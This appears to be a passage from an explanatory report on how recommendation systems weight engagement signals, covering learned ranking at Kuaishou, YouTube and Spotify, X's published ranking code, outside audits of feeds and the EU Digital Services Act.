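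In shopping, reinforcement learning can learn from purchases as well as clicks. *GRADE* (2025) chooses weights for each user in the marketplace search of the video app Kuaishou. It tries several sets of weights and learns from how well each does relative to the others. In a two-week test, GRADE raised the click rate by 0.60% and the conversion rate by 1.19% compared with a formula. A model trained by ordinary supervised learning raised them by 0.73% and 0.03%. Kuaishou has since deployed GRADE throughout the marketplace search.

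But reinforcement learning may not be necessary. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* trained its neural network directly on users' recorded actions and compared it with a reinforcement-learning model on two datasets. Each model's score was the sum of five accuracy scores, one per type of action, each with a maximum of 1. The direct method scored 3.919 against 3.907 on one dataset and 3.752 against 3.747 on the other. These differences are tiny, and an offline test of immediate actions can't show the benefits of planning ahead, but the results suggest that much of the gain from learned rankings comes from flexibility.

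Some systems no longer have weights to choose. In *xMTF*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine reinforcement learning with a model that has no explicit formula. EMER, Kuaishou's neural ranker for short videos, also has no explicit formula. *Uncertainty as Remedy* corrected the bias in the labels of EMER and of a second learned ranker, EASQ, and tested each new version for seven days on 5% of a main feed's traffic. Seven-day retention, time in the app and positive interactions rose in both tests, so developers can evidently improve such rankers without going back to a formula.

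### YouTube's learned ranking function

YouTube used to rank videos with a formula whose weights it tuned by Bayesian optimisation. Wu and colleagues explain that every new signal made the search for good weights harder, so engineers were reluctant to add signals or make the formula more flexible. They replaced the formula with small neural networks that have roughly 10,000 parameters in total and use information about the user and the video as well as the usual predictions.

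The system learns to predict a video's lift from data on which videos a page offered, which one the user clicked, if any, and how satisfied the user was with what they watched afterwards. Lift is the user's expected future satisfaction if they click on the video minus their expected future satisfaction if they leave the page without clicking. The expected satisfaction after leaving is above zero because people often come back through another page, such as YouTube's home page.

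Wu and colleagues assume that users look at videos from the top down. At each one they click, leave or move on to the next. The best order is then by

score = P(click) / [P(click) + P(leave)] × lift

This example compares two invented videos.

| Video | P(click) | P(leave) | Lift | Click × lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film trailer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Documentary | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

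If the trailer comes first, 60% of users go on to see the documentary, and the total lift is 1.2 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 1.50. If the documentary comes first, 88% go on to see the trailer, and the total is 0.5 + 0.88 × 1.2 = 1.56. The documentary should come first because more users continue to the next item after it, even though the trailer has a larger lift by itself.

The first version ranked by click × lift and beat the old formula by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%) on YouTube's main measure of long-run satisfaction. Switching to the full score added another 0.66%, so accounting better for how people go through a page seems to have helped about three times as much as replacing the tuned formula.

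Another experiment removed the value of leaving. The satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the measure for all of YouTube fell by 0.46%. The watch page had been credited with viewing that would have happened anyway. A team responsible only for that page would have seen an improvement, even if its estimates were very good.

The system trains continuously on data from the past few days, using about 1% of traffic. It also adjusts the weights on its secondary rewards to meet constraints, though staff still choose some of the reward settings through live experiments. The company no longer has to decide how much weight a click gets in the final formula, but it must decide how much of each secondary outcome it wants.

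### Spotify's early evidence on podcasts

Spotify looks further ahead, to how often someone will listen to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, give the score for a shelf of new suggestions:

score = P(user tries the show | sees it) × expected active days in the next 60

An active day is one on which the person listens to the show. If a comedy has a 4% chance of being tried and would then get 5 active days, it scores 0.20. A history show with a 2% chance and 15 active days scores 0.30 and ranks higher. Nobody has to choose a weight, because multiplying the chance by the active days gives expected days of listening.

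A show released last week doesn't yet have 60 days of listening to count. The older system ignored everyone who had discovered a show within the last 60 days and gave all new shows the same default. The newer one starts with an estimate from past shows and updates it each day based on whether listeners come back.

Suppose past shows average 8 active days, with a standard deviation of 4. The first listeners' behaviour suggests 14 days for a new show, with a standard error of 4. The two figures are equally precise, so the combined estimate is halfway between them, at 11. After a few weeks, listeners' behaviour still suggests 14 days, but the standard error has fallen to 2. That figure now counts four times as much as the average from past shows, so the combined estimate rises to 12.8. Spotify can therefore start recommending the show more often, weeks before the first listener reaches day 60.

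In a two-month A/B test, people who saw recently released shows under the new system were nearly 30% more likely to try one. Active days per recommendation seen rose by over 50%. The number of new shows recommended hardly changed, so the improvement came mostly from better choices of which ones to show. Across the whole shelf, active days rose by 7%, while people tried slightly fewer shows. Spotify later used the method to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of people.

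These are very large effects for an A/B test, partly because the old system had almost no information about how long people would stick with a new show. They include only listening that followed directly from a recommendation on the shelf. Some of that listening may have replaced other listening, so a 7% rise here doesn't mean people enjoyed Spotify 7% more.

The live test used only part of the method. The published version is a bandit algorithm, which learns from its own choices. It draws a random value from a probability distribution for how good each show is and recommends the show with the highest draw, so it sometimes recommends a show because its quality is uncertain. The version on Spotify ranked shows by the average of each distribution and did no deliberate exploration. The test is strong evidence for using early outcomes, but not for exploring through random draws.

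In simulations with Spotify's data, the algorithm's performance also depended heavily on its starting belief. With a belief fitted to past shows, it did nearly as well as if it could see all 60 days at once, but with an uninformative one it did about as badly as an algorithm that waited for the full 60 days. A new service without much history would therefore gain far less from the method. Ranking by whether listeners came back the next day also did poorly in the simulations.

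### Choosing what to maximise

All these methods estimate what a like or a click is worth instead of relying on guesses, but someone still has to choose the outcome the estimates are meant to predict. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* argues that there is no purely "bottom up" way to make such trade-offs, so designers must pick some overall measure of value. Developers describe most of their measures as long-term, but the periods they cover vary widely.

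| System | Outcome that the system predicts or maximises | Length of live test |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest's added predictions | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the visit | 3–4 weeks |
| Jeunen and colleagues' learned weights | A metric learned from past A/B tests | 2 weeks |
| YouTube's learned ranking function | Satisfaction with later watching, from a few days of data | About a week |
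| Spotify's podcast shelf | Days of listening over 60 days | 2 months |

Strong optimisation makes the choice of outcome more important. Suppose one set of weights retains 60.0% of users, 75% of whom say their time was well spent, while another retains 60.5%, of whom only 65% say so. A person comparing the two might well prefer the first. Software that maximises retention will always choose the second, and the more sets of weights it can try, the more likely it is to find one with this problem. Pinterest's engineers call a chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole" and reward recommendations that start one. Some users enjoy these chains, but others may wish they had stopped earlier.

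The developers have some good answers. Wang and colleagues say no single signal fully captures long-term value, so they combine several, including negative ones. The fall in hidden and reported Pins after their second test is mildly reassuring, though someone can regret an hour of browsing without having a particular Pin to report. YouTube includes a measure of satisfaction in the reward. Jeunen and colleagues treat retention as a strong sign of satisfaction and describe their gains as an important improvement in users' experience. That may be true, but people also return out of habit.

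Other tools could help people choose the outcome more carefully. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* suggests interactive optimisation, in which software shows people possible results and learns from their reactions which trade-offs they prefer. The paper reported in 2022 that recommender designers rarely used this method.

Learned weights are also harder to inspect than a published list like X's, because nobody can work out YouTube's trade-offs by reading 10,000 parameters. If a system changes its weights for each request, publishing the averages would not help much. When Zhou and colleagues gave everyone the average weights, the gains disappeared, so the averages leave out most of what made their system different.

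Developers reply that hand-tuning has drawbacks too. Jeunen and colleagues call it inefficient and expensive because there are so many possible weights. Weights that staff reached by trial and error may also be hard to justify, even if the list is short and easy to read. There are also compromises, such as *BONSAI* (2026), a form of Bayesian optimisation designed for simplicity and interpretability. Pinterest's downstream predictions enter an ordinary weighted sum, so its staff can still see the weight on each one, change it or set it to zero, though it's harder for them to see why the model expects one lamp to lead to more saves than another.

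## Checking the weights from outside the company

A platform's staff can run an A/B test to find out what a weight does, but outsiders can't. They can read what the company publishes, collect feeds from volunteers, or run experiments that don't need the company's permission. X is a good test of how much outsiders can learn in these ways, because it is the only major social network that has published any of its recommendation code.

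### What X has let outsiders run

In January 2026 X published the code of its new ranking system but removed the weights, citing "security reasons". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found the release of little use, and Çelebi's *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (2026) summarised their complaints. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the code gave the impression that someone could use it for an audit, when "that's not really possible at all". Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, said X had released the code but not the trained model needed to run it. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the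 code looks like.

The 2023 version already used predictions to score posts, as Narayanan noted at the time for the Knight First Amendment Institute, although Lazzaroni also said that it had counted real likes, shares and replies. That release had gaps too. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called it highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw nothing to suggest that the code wasn't authentic.

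Musk promised to update the new code every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The one update listed in the documentation for the May release is dated 15 May. In it, X addressed part of Lazzaroni's complaint by adding a small trained model of about 3 GB and a script that runs the whole process from finding posts to ranking them. An outsider could now enter a made-up user and some posts and get predictions back. But the model has only two transformer layers, and the live system uses a larger one, according to X's documentation as quoted by the anonymous blog onyxdigital.

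X published the weights in August. It also gave outside researchers early access, and they trained and ran the scoring model themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the scoring code works, but not that X's own model makes the same predictions, because those also depend on the training data.

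X withheld the systems that use its chatbot Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Kumari, X's reason was that spammers could use them to avoid detection. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, also lists the live model's parameters, the ad auction and several severity cutoffs as missing. X had replaced those cutoffs with the number 9.99.

In a pilot, X lets some users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of the labels it has attached to their account and posts. Someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts can look for a spam label, for example. They can't use the file to find out why an unlabelled post got a low score.

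None of this shows that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to let third parties check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would need access to X's servers. Reviewers could, for instance, sample real feed requests, recompute every score from the logged predictions and the public weights, and compare the resulting order with what users saw.

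### Why published weights don't predict the feed

Suppose two platforms use identical weights, including a high weight on replies, but people mostly reply to friends on one and to strangers who annoy them on the other. The first platform's feeds will fill with posts from friends, and the second's with posts from irritating strangers. Someone who read only the weights couldn't tell the platforms apart.

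For this reason, Narayanan argues that data matter much more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, applies the argument to politics in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He thinks that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions, so a model trained on reactions will favour them without anyone programming it to. The code is compatible with his claim but can't confirm it, so researchers need to look at feeds to test it.

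Even someone who could compute every score exactly would sometimes get the order of the feed wrong, because other parts of the system also change what people see. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X applies 26 more visibility checks to a post when the viewer doesn't follow its author, so X can drop a post from strangers' feeds and still show it to followers. After ranking posts, X may move them so that ads appear only next to suitable ones. If a user refreshes the feed within three minutes, the system can reuse up to 750 posts it has already scored.

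Creators draw confident conclusions anyway. The January release contained no weights, but one post after it telling people that X would reward conversation got more than 350,000 views.

### Asking users about the posts they get

Researchers can learn what a feed promotes without seeing its code, by recording what it shows and asking people about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each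 one.

The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their political opponents | −0.17 |
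| How happy readers felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Engagement ranking was slightly better than chronological order at showing people tweets they wanted. It did worse only for political tweets, so the study doesn't support the idea that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike overall.

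Milli, Carroll and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what they had said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This result is encouraging, although the pool was tiny and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of it. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

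The participants were crowd workers who were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. They also rated every tweet, whereas someone scrolling would have skipped many.

### Comparing feeds with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) prompted Nikita Bier's defence of X's reply weight. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 participants how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgements then rated which of these values each post expressed.

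The researchers considered only posts from accounts each person followed, and estimated how the values expressed in a post changed its chance of getting into the "For You" feed. This is better in one respect than comparing ranked with chronological tweets, because X's recommendations of strangers' posts can't explain the result.

Epstein and colleagues measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose someone ranks caring first, nature second and tradition third. X's ranking favoured posts about tradition, slightly demoted posts about nature and more strongly demoted posts about caring. The correlation for these three values would be −1.

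Across all 19 values, people's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed and −0.15 with what the ranking amplified. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the ranking tended to favour posts that matched them less. The next table gives the figures by party.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
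| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the ranking amplified, in a replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |

The gap between the parties appeared in both studies. The negative result for Republicans was small in the first study and reversed in the replication, so it's safer to say that the ranking conflicted with Democrats' values and was roughly neutral for Republicans.

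Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's article on the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table supports this only for replies, since likes and reposts went to posts that matched people's values.

Epstein's explanation, that angry replies bring people more of what angers them, would therefore apply mainly to Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study, but with the 2023 weights they would contribute between half and two-thirds of the three actions' combined score, if the predictions were right on average. With the August 2026 weights, their share would be between 27% and 42%. The explanation is plausible for 2024, but the mechanism may have weakened since.

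The evidence on replies is thin, however. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so the reply figures probably rest on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues write that their explanation still needs a causal test.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Neither study could show whether the feed changes people over time. A team led by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya tested this by randomly assigning 4,965 active American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature*. The algorithmic feed led people to use X more, adopt more conservative policy priorities and follow more conservative activists. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on who they followed.

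A likely reason for this asymmetry is that following is hard to undo. If the algorithm introduces someone to ten activists and they follow them all, the activists stay in the feed when the algorithm goes. (People who were using the chronological feed before the experiment may also simply have been easier to influence than people who weren't.)

This helps explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues recount, Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party after up to three months. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had little effect on X either. Like an ordinary A/B test, it also couldn't detect any effect on what publishers and politicians write. Many commentators nevertheless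 took the result as evidence that ranking doesn't affect politics.

Other audits of Twitter have reached different results. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) used automated accounts with no political leaning of their own and found no strong or consistent political bias in the feed. What the bots saw depended heavily on the first accounts they followed. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used data from volunteers and found that for 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified far-left accounts they followed by 22% (95% interval 5% to 43%). This result and the seemingly opposite one that Epstein and colleagues found for Democrats can both be right, because the crowdsourced audit measured the politics of authors, Epstein and colleagues measured the values in posts, and Twitter changed its ranking between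 the two studies.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake TikTok accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks they collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found that the two kinds of account got systematically different mixes of partisan content. Researchers can make clean comparisons with fake accounts because they control everything the accounts do, but they can't learn from them whether a real user would have welcomed a recommendation.

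### From a whole feed to one weight

All of these studies compare the existing version of X, TikTok or Facebook with an alternative. A chronological feed has no reply weight, but it also has no like weight, predictions, posts from strangers or limit on repeated authors. If people see angrier posts in the ranked feed, any of these differences could be responsible.

Researchers also can't divide the effect of ranking among the weights, because the signals overlap. Suppose a ranked feed is 0.24 standard deviations more hostile than a chronological one. Setting either the reply weight or the quote weight to zero might reduce the difference by only 0.02, because the other weight promotes the same posts. Setting both to zero could reduce it by 0.15. A team that tested each weight alone would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

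Small effects also take far more people to detect. By the same rule of thumb as for retention tests, an experiment with two separate groups needs about 16 / 0.24² ≈ 280 people per group to detect a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, and about 28,000 per group to detect a tenth of that difference. Academic teams can recruit enough people for the larger effect but rarely for the smaller one, which largely explains why they test whole feeds.

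### Designs that come closer

A browser extension can re-sort a feed, such as X's, before the user sees it. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to the original or the new order, so that only the order of posts differs between the groups. Milli, Carroll and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared. This result is useful because a platform might otherwise refuse such a change for fear of losing engagement.

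*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the weights themselves. Participants said how much they wanted to see posts expressing each value on the list that Epstein and colleagues used, and the software combined these weights with its ratings of the posts. In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from the engagement-based feeds. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein warns that a similar extension his team built could just echo people's tastes.

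Extensions can't access X's predictions, though. To test what would happen if X halved its reply weight, an extension can only estimate each post's chance of a reply and reorder the posts accordingly. It can also reorder only the posts X has already chosen to send.

Replaying the public code gets closer to the real formula. Researchers could collect posts and histories from volunteers, run the scoring code with the published weights, run it again with one weight changed and compare the two rankings. The weak point is the model that supplies the predictions. In an invented example, a friend's photo has a 9% chance of a like, a stranger's argument has a 4% chance, and likes have a weight of 0.5. The live model predicts a 0.2% chance of a reply to the photo and a 1% chance of a reply to the argument. A smaller model, which distinguishes less well between posts, predicts 0.4% and 0.8%.

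| Model | Reply weight | Photo's score | Argument's score | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 5 | 0.055 | 0.070 | Argument |
| Live | 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.045 | Photo |
| Smaller | 5 | 0.065 | 0.060 | Photo |
| Smaller | 2.5 | 0.055 | 0.040 | Photo |

On the real platform, halving the reply weight would put the photo first. In the replay, it changes nothing, because the smaller model already ranked the photo first. Even with the right code and weights, researchers would wrongly conclude that the reply weight made no difference. They could guard against this by first checking whether the replay reproduces the order that volunteers actually saw. If it doesn't, its results for other weights are unreliable.

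Outsiders can also estimate a weight's effect when a company publishes a change to it. X's reply bonus for mutual followers applies to their original posts but not to their replies and reposts, so an extension that was already recording feeds before the change could compare how the two kinds fared. Suppose original posts by mutual followers rise from 10% of the feed to 15%, while their replies and reposts rise from 5% to 5.5%. Replies and reposts grew by a tenth without the bonus, so original posts would probably have grown by a tenth too, to about 11%, and the bonus would account for the remaining 4 percentage points. The estimate assumes that nothing else affected the two kinds differently that month and that the bonus didn't reduce the share of replies and reposts. But it isolates the effect of one weight on the live system, which a study of a whole feed can't do.

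Only the platform can run the most direct test, a year-long holdout with a different reply weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a holdout mechanism in X's August code that assigns each pair of a post and a viewer to one of 100 groups and can withhold the post from the viewer in a chosen percentage of those groups. X could use this to measure what happens when people miss some posts, but to test a weight it would have to hold out users instead of these pairs. The mechanism is set to zero by default, and outsiders can't tell from the public code whether X uses it.

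### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

As onyxdigital notes, this covers only the main parameters, so a platform doesn't have to publish every weight. It could plausibly comply by writing that replies count for more than likes because they show stronger interest. A user reading that wouldn't know whether "more" meant twice or 27 times, or what probability of a reply the model predicts.

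Article 17 requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post for breaking the rules, including by making it less visible. X's label tool could help provide those reasons. But if a post ranks low only because the model predicts few likes, its author would probably have no right to an explanation.

The law sets stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, create for public debate, minors, mental health and other areas, and they must take steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit each year and offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. Regulators can order them to explain how their algorithms work and are tested. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can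 request internal data to study these risks. In principle, a team could request the results of past tests of the reply weight, which would answer questions that can't be answered by reading the code.

Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but they have so far had more success enforcing simpler duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The fine wasn't about ranking, and X didn't fix any of the three faults by publishing its code the next month, although TechCrunch linked the release to the fine in its headline, *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*. In January 2026 the Commission widened a separate investigation of X's recommender to include the switch to a Grok-based system.

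It is easier for a regulator to prove that an advertising archive lacks information than that a weight harms public debate. Proving that harm requires the kind of evidence that outside studies have struggled to produce. Risk assessments don't fully solve this problem, because platforms write their own.

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms publish the data and weights their recommenders use and explain how they measure long-term value to users. It also recommends that they exclude some users from design changes for a year or more and publish the overall results, which independent auditors would check. This would routinely make the most informative evidence public. But companies would still choose how to measure long-term value, and retention would be a tempting choice. A single holdout from all changes also wouldn't show the effect of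 any one weight. To measure that, platforms would have to run separate groups for the most important weights.

### Gaming, trade secrets and privacy

One reason companies give for keeping ranking systems secret is that spammers would exploit what they learned. Narayanan replies that platforms can detect gaming and make their rankings harder to game, though he adds that this was difficult for a company that had just let so many engineers go. X withheld its weights for security reasons in January but published them seven months later, which weakens the case for keeping weights secret.

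The objection is stronger for the systems that detect spam. If a spammer can run the detector and knows that X drops anything above 0.8, they can reword a message until it scores below that. Knowing that replies have a weight of 5 helps them much less, because they still have to get people to reply. X's decision to publish the weights and withhold the detectors is therefore quite reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the detectors treat some groups unfairly. X could let approved auditors check this without making the detectors public.

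Trade secrets are a similar problem. Messing notes that technology companies very rarely open up a product their income depends on. A rival would gain little from X's weights alone, because staff chose them to suit X's model and users. It would gain more from the trained model and the experiment results. If a researcher's data request would expose trade secrets, the DSA allows the platform to ask for changes to the request, but the platform must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

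Privacy is the best reason not to publish everything. Narayanan accepts that Twitter couldn't release its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, but argues that platforms should at least publish the signals and weights, which contain no personal data. Outside researchers have to be careful too, because volunteers can agree to share their own feeds but can't consent for the people who wrote the posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected only public tweets. Bots avoid using volunteers' data, but *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* warns that they may interact with people who haven't consented, and may even spread misinformation.

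Publishing results from large experiments raises fewer of these problems. A platform could report that halving the reply weight for a million users reduced angry posts by 5% and left retention unchanged. That report would reveal nothing about any individual and help spammers very little, and the public would learn more about the reply weight from it than from the weight's value.
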